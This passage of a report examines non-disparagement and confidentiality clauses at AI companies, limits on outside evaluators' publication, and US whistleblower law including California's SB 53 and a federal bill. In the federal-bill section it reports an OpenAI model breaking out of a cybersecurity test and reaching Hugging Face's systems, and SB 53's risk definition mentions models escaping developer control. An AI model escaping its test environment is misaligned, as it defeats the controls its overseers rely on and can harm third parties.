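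Former employees have continued to take part in share sales. Kate Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, listed them among the planned sellers in a deal that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI completed a purchase of about $7 billion in shares from current and former employees, instead of bringing in outside investors, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Neither report describes OpenAI excluding anyone for criticizing it, though an excluded person might not have told a reporter.

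### Confidentiality and the policy on raising concerns

OpenAI left in force the confidentiality agreements that employees sign when they join. Twelve days after the memo, the signers of the *Right to Warn* letter still gave those agreements as the reason they could not voice their concerns, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details they gave. Barnes considered confidentiality a bigger obstacle than non-disparagement, because confidentiality agreements already cover any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company.

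OpenAI later published its rules on what employees may report and to whom, first in a three-page policy in October 2024 and then in a 13-page revision on January 12, 2026. In the revised *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general, without telling the company first. Staff can also report AI safety concerns internally and anonymously, for example if they think the company has broken its own safety framework or launched a model with too few safeguards.

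The list of authorities does not include the press, and OpenAI classes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. The policy mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law may protect someone who goes to the media after a report has led to no action, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. An employee in San Francisco can therefore take internal evidence to the authorities but not to a newspaper, as was the case under the old exit agreement.

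The policy also gives former employees less protection. It covers personnel, whom OpenAI defines as employees, contractors and others who provide services to the company. Former employees are mentioned only in the European appendix, where EU law requires their inclusion, so it is unclear whether the ban on retaliation would protect a former employee in California if OpenAI excluded them from a share sale.

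In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, judged the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. The review found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but it found no binding language that would make the promises against retaliation enforceable beyond what the law already requires. Much of the policy, like the memo, therefore depends on OpenAI keeping its word.

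### The terms in 2026

If OpenAI has kept its 2024 promise, its standard exit papers should no longer contain a non-disparagement clause. The promise covered only those papers, so a departing employee who negotiates an individual settlement, perhaps after a dispute, may still agree to stay silent. Outsiders don't know how many such settlements exist.

When OpenAI (2026) published the revised policy, it wrote that revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited under confidentiality agreements for current and former employees", subject to the right to make protected disclosures. The company still acts on breaches by current staff. In autumn 2026 it parted ways with three researchers who it said had violated its rules on sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise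 awkward questions* that the episode showed that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The current terms on equity are harder to establish. The contracts that Vox published predate OpenAI's restructuring, so they do not show whether the documents for today's shares give the company similar powers. After whistleblowers complained to the securities regulator, US Senator Grassley asked OpenAI in August whether it had changed the language of its agreements and requested copies (Grassley, 2024). The current exit and equity documents would show which of its 2024 promises OpenAI has written into its contracts.

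## Silence clauses at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and for outside evaluators

OpenAI tied its silence clause to equity that employees had already earned. Anthropic mostly tied its clause to severance, as Meta did in the best-known case of enforcement, and Google DeepMind put one in the employment contracts of its London staff. These differences affect what a person loses by refusing to sign. Departing employees who turn down severance give up money the company did not owe them, and a job candidate may not be hired without agreeing to the clause.

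### Anthropic: silence in return for severance

In mid-2024, a few weeks after OpenAI backed down over its non-disparagement agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He said he knew this from private information he could not share. According to Habryka, Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company or tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

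Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded for the company in early July, in a post on the forum collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included "standard" non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had since decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1. He said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose that, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. McCandlish posted from a new, unverified account, but co-founder Jack Clark confirmed on Twitter that this was Anthropic's official position.

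McCandlish expressed regret that some earlier agreements were "unclear" about whether signers could mention the clause. Habryka objected to that wording and asked whether it was "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew about had said very clearly that signers could not.

The wording of one contract supports Habryka. Neel Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and signed a concealed non-disparagement clause in return for a cash payment. He later published the main terms, which required both sides to keep confidential "the terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances that led to his departure. That is stricter than the text of OpenAI's release, which covered the terms but did not mention the agreement's existence.

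McCandlish then clarified, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He meant that anyone who had signed one could now say so, whatever an earlier secrecy clause had said. Habryka replied that this did not answer his question, and asked for a plain confirmation that Anthropic had asked people to sign such agreements. Now that Nanda's text is public, there is little left to confirm. McCandlish may not have known how explicit the contracts were, and one person who had signed a concealed clause thought that quite possible.

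Under the non-disparagement clause in Nanda's contract, each party promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so a true remark could still breach it if it was disparaging. The contract allowed him to report crimes and regulatory breaches, and to make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law. After the argument on LessWrong began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it released him from both the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses.

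McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and confidentiality obligations, "e.g. from mutual agreements". A company can therefore release a former employee from a mutual agreement while remaining bound by it. OpenAI instead excluded mutual clauses from its release of former employees.

Nanda signed under much better conditions than departing OpenAI employees did. He had no equity to lose, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated some changes. He did not contest the silence clauses. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing to sign. So fair procedure does not by itself prevent people from giving up their right to criticise for too little in return, especially when they have no particular criticism in mind.

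Once he was free to speak, he had little to reveal. He described himself as broadly a fan of Anthropic and said he had recommended its safety jobs to several friends. His biggest criticism was that the company seemed willing to push the frontier of AI capabilities and worsen the race between developers without giving clear public reasons. He also disliked concealed non-disparagement clauses in general. Under the contract, a cautious person would have kept even these mild criticisms private.

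It is unclear how many people signed something similar. McCandlish said the terms were in severance agreements by default but did not say how many departing employees had received such an agreement. One former employee who left in June 2023 wrote that Anthropic had not offered them such an agreement. Several current staff said they were not bound by one either, but this is weaker evidence because employees would normally first see a severance agreement when they leave.

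The general promise was also narrower than the release Nanda got. It covered "concerns about safety at Anthropic", and Nanda asked whether that meant the company would enforce the clause against all other criticism. For example, a former employee who wanted to write that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken an AI law might consider this a safety concern, but the company might call it a political disagreement. That person would have done better to ask for a full release, as Nanda advised, though asking meant telling the company that they might want to speak.

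Several forum users asked why Anthropic had not disclosed its own clauses when the OpenAI story broke. A later critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, makes the harsher charge that Anthropic backed off only after public criticism of OpenAI's similar practice. Anthropic began to change its paperwork on June 1, nine days after OpenAI's memo to former staff, which fits that charge. But this was also about a month before Habryka's accusation forced the company to respond. Anthropic seems to have corrected its practice before anyone outside complained, while leaving people who had already signed to believe they were still bound.

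### Google DeepMind: a clause signed on the way in

Google DeepMind's clause became public because a departing engineer, Sofia Liguori, decided to ignore it. She had joined the London laboratory in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. She objected to Google's military business, in particular to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon have with Israel, and to a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon.

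*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori first tried to change things from inside, writing to her immediate colleagues about Nimbus soon after she returned from maternity leave in August 2025. A senior manager refused her request to discuss it in a team meeting. She began posting news articles in internal channels, and said that those containing the word "genocide" were deleted for breaking a rule on aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal, which went ahead in April 2026.

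*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on October 20, published her resignation letter, and then gave interviews. She told the BBC that she had decided to disregard a contract that in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

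Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) is based on an interview she gave days before the press reported any assurance from Google. She said that Google's own staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company that the Nimbus contract might facilitate human rights violations. She thought the legal risk was worth taking and encouraged others to take it, arguing that the limits people perceive are not always the real ones.

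Liguori was not the only one to leave. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over military work. After Liguori spoke, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion about it, some referring to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post published the story on November 3.

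Some staff had to check whether they had signed the clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had signed it as a condition of employment, so it would have been one paragraph among many in their hiring paperwork. People who have forgotten a clause aren't deterred by it, so it probably starts to affect their behaviour when they consider speaking and check the contract, or when a colleague's case puts it in the news. The clause may therefore have silenced more people in late October, as it became a scandal, than it had in September.

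In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the part of its contracts for new hires that extended the ban beyond the end of employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quoted the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Liguori had used internal channels for about eight months, but her complaint was about who the customers were, which a channel designed for safety reports may not handle well.

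People who have already left DeepMind are still under contracts that forbid criticism, but the executive has said Google won't enforce that ban. Current employees with old contracts may not criticise the company now, and will have to rely on the same assurance after they resign. New hires will be free to criticise it after they leave, without needing that assurance. While they work there, they probably face the same limits as everyone else, since Google described removing only the restriction that applied after employment. Most employers would discipline staff who attacked them in public, even without such a clause.

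The protesting employees want Google to remove the language from existing contracts because an executive's assurance leaves them unsure what they may say (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee told the Post. OpenAI's former staff faced the same difference in 2024 between a company not enforcing a clause and releasing people from it.

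That argument may be unfair about why Google wrote the clause. Companies copy contract terms from one template to the next for years, and Google's willingness to drop the restriction for new hires suggests that it did not value the restriction much. The argument is stronger as a reason for Google not to keep the clause. If the company does not intend to sue former staff for criticism, it gains nothing legitimate from leaving the threat in their contracts, and it could remove the threat by sending each of them a short letter of release.

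Google's concession was about criticism, and none of the reports describes any loosening of confidentiality. Some coverage blurred the two. The A.V. Club called the clause an NDA and wrote that the company had begun removing "the NDA" from new contracts.

In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, published on December 1, Steinhorn (2026) wrote that Google was looking to amend the existing contracts retroactively because of Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn quoted no statement from Google, and Google had not yet made the change, so for now it is safest to treat the old clauses as still in place.

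DeepMind's London employees are due to vote on a union that would negotiate for about 1,200 people, which may give them another way to contest the lifetime clause. According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, management argues that a union may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts staff work on. A restriction on speech is part of the terms of employment, so it seems easier to bargain over than the choice of customers, but management could well resist that too. Google has not disclosed how many people signed the clause. The 1,200 figure is only a rough guide, because some of those employees may not have signed it and an unknown number of former employees did.

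Liguori told Steinhorn that, from her research, no other leading AI laboratory has a non-disparagement clause as restrictive as Google's. The clause is unusual in requiring lifelong silence from everyone at hiring, with no separate payment for the promise. But OpenAI's exit clause also had no end date, and it put far more money at risk. According to McCandlish, Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in some employment contracts outside the United States until at least mid-2024. Google's clause may be the most restrictive now known to be in force, but other companies' contracts are mostly secret, so some may be just as restrictive.

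### Meta: what happens when a company enforces

Meta is the first company discussed here that is known to have taken a former employee to court or arbitration for criticism. The case concerned its years as Facebook. Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy there until she was dismissed in 2017, and she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused senior executives of misconduct and described the company's efforts to enter China.

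Meta went to arbitration within days of learning about the book. Because full arbitration can take a year or more, the rules let a party ask for an emergency arbitrator, who can issue temporary orders almost at once. On March 12, the day after publication, the arbitrator found that Meta was likely to show that Wynn-Williams had breached the severance agreement. The arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, stop disparaging Meta and its executives, and do what she could to prevent further distribution.

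The arbitrator did not decide whether anything in the book was true. Truth hardly matters under a non-disparagement clause, so the procedure is much faster than a libel case. Meta disputed the contents, calling the book a mixture of old, previously reported claims and false accusations against its executives. It also said it had dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that an investigation at the time had found her allegations of harassment misleading and unfounded.

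The publisher, which had signed nothing with Meta, kept selling the book, and it reached the top of the New York Times bestseller list, probably helped by the publicity from Meta's case. However, the order stopped Wynn-Williams from discussing the book, so she could not publicly answer Meta's rebuttal or take questions from interviewers who wanted to test her account.

Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach of her agreement. Senator Josh Hawley raised the figure when she testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, and the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that September that the case was pushing Wynn-Williams close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that the amount applied to material violations of an agreement Wynn-Williams had entered voluntarily, and that she had not had to pay anything so far. If each interview counted as a separate material violation,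 a book tour with twenty interviews would cost her $1 million. As with OpenAI's equity threat, the lack of payments by September 2025 is weak evidence of how strongly the penalty restrained her.

Meta has a real grievance, because Wynn-Williams accepted severance in exchange for her silence, with no threat to property she already owned, and then spoke out. But the clause let Meta respond publicly while she could not, on subjects such as its dealings with an authoritarian government, which matter much more to the public than the reasons for one dismissal.

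The eight years between the signature and the arbitration are also relevant to other companies' assurances. In 2024 there was no known case of Meta enforcing this contract, and a signer might reasonably have concluded that it never would. Later managers can still invoke a clause that stays in a contract, and they may face a book or a campaign that the people who gave the assurance did not foresee.

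### Evaluators and other outsiders under contract

Companies also make confidentiality agreements with outside evaluators. Evaluators need access to unreleased models and sometimes to internal documents, and companies set conditions on that access. Evaluators matter to the public because they appear independent, so a hidden condition can mislead people more than an employee's silence would.

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems written by professional mathematicians and meant to measure how well AI systems reason. Epoch did not acknowledge that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on it.

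Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented the group from revealing who paid and from revealing that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. He wrote that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check results independently.

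The restriction in Epoch's contract closely resembles a secrecy-of-terms clause, because it hid a relationship that readers needed to know about to judge the evidence. Nothing in Besiroglu's account suggests that the contract also prevented Epoch from criticising OpenAI. For about six weeks, mathematicians and journalists discussed FrontierMath as an independent test. Some contributors had written problems without knowing which company would receive them, and a few might have declined had they known. OpenAI's funding does not show that the score was wrong, and it is sensible for a developer to commission a difficult benchmark. The damage came from concealing the funding, and disclosing it on the first day would have avoided most of the harm.

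A company can also ask to read an evaluator's report before publication. In August 2025 METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR disclosed in the report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval because METR had received sensitive information, and that its other published reports had not had this condition. It is reasonable to let a company check that a report doesn't reveal trade secrets or help attackers, but a company that can refuse approval can also block a conclusion it dislikes. METR's disclosure at least let readers take the condition into account, which Epoch's contract had not allowed.

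Two arrangements from late 2026 give evaluators more access and are more open about the company's control over their reports. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

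OpenAI (2026) followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

The effect of these powers depends largely on how the companies use them. Suppose an assessor finds that a company shortened a safety test to meet a launch date. The company might ask to redact the test's name and a description of the weakness it looks for, which would leave the main finding intact. It might also argue that the launch schedule is confidential, and then readers would learn that the test was shortened but not why. Anthropic's arrangement describes redactions as "narrow", which should rule out the second request, though it would help to know who decides when the company and the assessor disagree.

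Delaying a report can matter even if it hides little, because a report published two months after a launch is useful to historians and regulators but cannot affect the decision to launch. OpenAI seems able only to request a delay, so an assessor could refuse. But an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to agree, much as a former employee with unsold equity has a reason to stay on good terms. The agreed scope also limits what can become public, because assessors cannot report on parts of the company they were not allowed to examine.

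Some individual evaluators have also been bound by earlier contracts with developers. Beth Barnes of METR, for example, was bound by OpenAI's non-disparagement clause until 2024. An organisation can negotiate strong publication rights and still employ people who have promised never to criticise a developer. A statement about publication rights is therefore more reassuring if it also covers the staff's personal obligations.

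### Where the terms remain unknown

Far less is public about other developers. Microsoft announced in 2022 that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or a breach of wage law. That list does not include rushed safety tests, which may be legal, and the announcement left unclear whether former workers may criticise the company in general. The terms at xAI and at Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are unknown.

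The available comparisons of AI companies cover whistleblowing policies rather than silence clauses. AIWI has campaigned for companies to publish these internal policies. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which grades developers on their safety practices, found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full, and noted that it did so after the press exposed its non-disparagement clauses. Such a policy may not reveal what a company asks people to sign when they leave, so a company could earn credit for an excellent policy while paying departing employees severance to stay silent.

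The table below has the most detail on companies whose former employees talked, so an empty cell is not evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic was using a concealed clause by mid-2022, two years before the public heard about it, and DeepMind's lifetime clause became widely known only after Liguori resigned.

| Company | Clause | Trigger | Duration | Present status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
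| OpenAI | One-way non-disparagement; secrecy of terms | Departure, with vested equity at risk | Life | Company promised in 2024 to drop non-disparagement from standard exit papers and release former staff, except from mutual clauses | Vox, CNBC |
| Anthropic | Non-disparagement; secrecy of terms and existence, and mutual, in Nanda's contract | Severance; some non-US employment contracts | No end date in the wording Nanda published; otherwise unknown | Removal from standard agreements began June 2024; promise not to enforce against safety concerns; Nanda fully released | McCandlish, Nanda |
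| Google DeepMind, UK | Non-disparagement | Hiring | Life in old contracts; no restriction after departure in new ones | Promise not to enforce against former staff; amendment of old contracts reported as under consideration | Radar Digital, Steinhorn |
| Meta | Non-disparagement, in Wynn-Williams's contract | Severance | Enforced after eight years; end date unknown | Emergency order of March 2025; final outcome and current standard terms unknown | Arbitrator's order, Haigh |
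| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | US agreements since 2022 allow disclosure of listed kinds of illegal conduct | Microsoft's announcement |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Chinese developers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

For outsiders, the contracts govern publication and disclosure, and whether any of them also forbids criticism is unknown.

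| Outside party | Company's control | Trigger | Duration | Present status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Secrecy about OpenAI's funding and data access | Contract for FrontierMath | Until about the o3 announcement in December 2024 | Funding and access now public | Besiroglu |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow redactions, no veto | Employee-like access | Unknown | Announced October 2026 | Anthropic |
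| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay | Embedded assessment | Unknown | Announced November 2026 | OpenAI |

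## Which clauses the law will enforce and which speech it protects

Someone who has signed a silence clause can sometimes break it without legal consequences, depending on whether the clause is valid and whether the law protects that person's speech to that listener on that subject. The First Amendment right to free speech seldom helps, because it restrains the US government, and a silence clause is a promise to a private company.

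Legal protection goes mostly to people who report illegal conduct to an authority. Warnings about AI often concern legal conduct, and the people who give them often want the public to hear them. The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, quoted by the Institute for Law and AI, complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity".

### Is the clause valid?

OpenAI's exit agreement was open to two objections under general contract law. First, letting departing employees keep equity they had already earned may not have counted as payment for a new promise. Second, the lifelong promise not to criticise the company came as a surprise, because the equity agreement had warned employees only of a general release, which does not normally include such a promise. OpenAI could have answered that employees had agreed to a release in whatever form the company found acceptable.

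A company can easily avoid these objections. Courts rarely ask whether an exchange was generous, so a modest payment, or a promise by the company not to disparage the employee, would probably have been enough. Severance clauses like those at Anthropic and Meta came with new money, so the objections barely apply to them. California also voids a release that an employer demands before paying wages already due, but it is unclear whether units in a holding company count as wages.

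The objections were most useful to someone who had a lawyer and had not yet signed, because anyone who had signed would have had to raise them in arbitration.

Employees can also challenge a clause under US labour law. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital offered severance to 11 employees it was permanently laying off, on condition that they did not disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that merely offering such an agreement was illegal, because employees who signed would give up their right to discuss working conditions with each other and the public. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the board's broader reasoning. The board often reverses such rulings when its majority changes, and this one overturned two decisions from 2020.

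The ruling gives AI researchers only limited protection. Labour law excludes supervisors, people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, so it probably does not protect the head of a safety team. It also protects talk about working conditions much better than talk about products. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention their pay dispute. A researcher who says "we were too overworked to test the model properly" therefore has a better case than one who says "the model is dangerous". An employee must also file a charge within six months.

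Since 2022, California has not allowed exit agreements to stop employees from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include any conduct the employee has good reason to think is illegal. A non-disparagement clause must state this exception, and the employer must give the employee at least five business days to consider the agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that requirement. The California rule applies whoever the audience is, so it can protect a statement to a newspaper. But legislators wrote it with harassment and discrimination in mind, and it does not protect an employee who criticizes a lawful decision by the company. The federal Speak Out Act, also passed in 2022, is narrower and covers only clauses about sexual harassment or assault that people signed before a dispute arose.

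### May this person speak to this listener?

A clause that is valid in general may still be unenforceable against someone who reports to the authorities. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, and a company can break it just by writing a clause that hinders reporting. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering firm KBR $130,000 over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations to get the legal department's approval before discussing those investigations, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the form had silenced. Penalties have since grown, and one case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in a payment of $18 million, according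 to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

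The exit agreement that Vox had published two months earlier allowed signers to give information to government agencies. The allegation about consent therefore probably rested on other contracts, such as those employees signed when they joined, or on earlier versions. If the whistleblowers described those contracts accurately, OpenAI had a real problem under the rule, because the SEC would not have needed to show that they had silenced anyone. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so the lack of an announcement would not have shown that it had rejected the complaint.

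The rule covers only securities law. An employee who knows that the company told investors it had completed a safety test it never ran could report that to the SEC, but one who thinks a test was poor has no securities violation to report if the company described the test honestly.

Employees of listed companies have some further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 when they report fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. The act protects reports to federal agencies, members of Congress and managers. Anthropic's staff can use it more easily since the company's listing in November 2026.

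Trade-secret law has a similar exception. Since 2016, people have been immune from trade-secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. A researcher could show an official a confidential training method if it were evidence of a crime. The immunity does not cover revealing the method to a journalist, or to an official as evidence of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

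California's general whistleblower statute also protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or to a manager who can act on them. The Institute for Law and AI called it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Employees need reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke the law, but they don't have to be right about the law.

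### Is the subject covered?

Until 2026, a Californian researcher who thought a legal launch might kill people could find little in these statutes to rely on. The California Legislature filled part of the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and regulates frontier developers, defined by the computing power they use to train their models. SB 53 forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting either of two things:

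- a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or
- a breach of the act's own requirements on transparency and safety.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. Engineers who discover a danger outside their own job do not get this protection, though they keep their right under the general statute to report breaches of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

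The definition of catastrophic risk requires that the developer's conduct create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

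SB 53's "single incident" wording excludes some dangers even if they harm many people. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred deaths in a hundred separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a whistleblower coalition cited the case of a teenager named Adam. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs before his death, and the coalition argued that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns outside the company. It is not clear that SB 53 would have provided that protection.

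Within these limits, the act is fairly strong. An employee who sues need only show that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief and must consider the effect of the retaliation on other employees. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

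The public learns little from this system even when it works. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year, starting in 2027. If an official acts on a report that a company skipped a test, an outsider reading the annual summary may still be unable to tell which company it was.

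### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect many more people, including current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report any breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and people could report a danger of this kind even if nobody had broken the law.

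Sayidali and colleagues give an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Existing law might not have protected an employee who had warned a government body of that danger beforehand. Federal law protects government employees who warn of substantial and specific dangers, but private-sector workers mostly need to point to a particular kind of wrongdoing to be protected. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the only state exception.

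The bill protects employees who report to much the same people as under California's law: regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to act. It does not protect speaking to the press. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

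Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long line of industry-specific whistleblower laws, including one for nuclear energy in 1978. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that supports the bill, calculates that whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the civil fraud money the United States recovered from 1987 to 2023. This is good evidence that insiders can expose fraud, but weak evidence for the bill, because US fraud law pays successful whistleblowers a share of the money and the bill offers no reward.

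### Where the bill may fall short, and the case against it

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the most robust federal proposal so far, but they see three gaps. The first is that the bill would defeat a silence clause after someone had spoken and the company had retaliated, but would not punish the company for writing the clause. A researcher deciding whether to call a regulator could still fear an expensive lawsuit, even one they would eventually win. Sayidali and colleagues propose a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17. SB 53 already has a similar ban, which forbids developers to enter into such contracts with the smaller group of employees it covers.

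The second gap concerns people the company does not pay. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, which leaves out unpaid academics and invited testers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes the same point about volunteers. Staff of an outside evaluator may also have no protection against the developer, because a different organisation employs them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose extending the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This seems worth doing, since a developer can punish an inconvenient evaluator by ending that access.

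The third gap is that the bill does not mention equity. Its ban on discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" might cover a company that cancelled a critic's shares or excluded them from a sale. Double back pay would do little for someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position, with most of the family's wealth in OpenAI units. A court might award compensation for the units, or it might find the value of private-company shares too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues suggest that one sentence in the bill could settle this.

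Gitau and colleagues would also delete the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because a whistleblower may have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. They would also protect disclosure to the public when reporting to an authority had failed or would be futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious. This last change matters most for public evidence, because without it a former employee who goes to a newspaper would have about the same protection as now.

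The case against the bill gets less attention. On the Lawfare podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI saw no real downside to the bill and thought the strongest objection was that it did not go far enough. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a trade-off between protecting disclosure and protecting trade secrets, but concludes that the bill safeguards employers' legitimate interests. That conclusion is mostly right, because a report to a regulator does not disclose a training method to a competitor.

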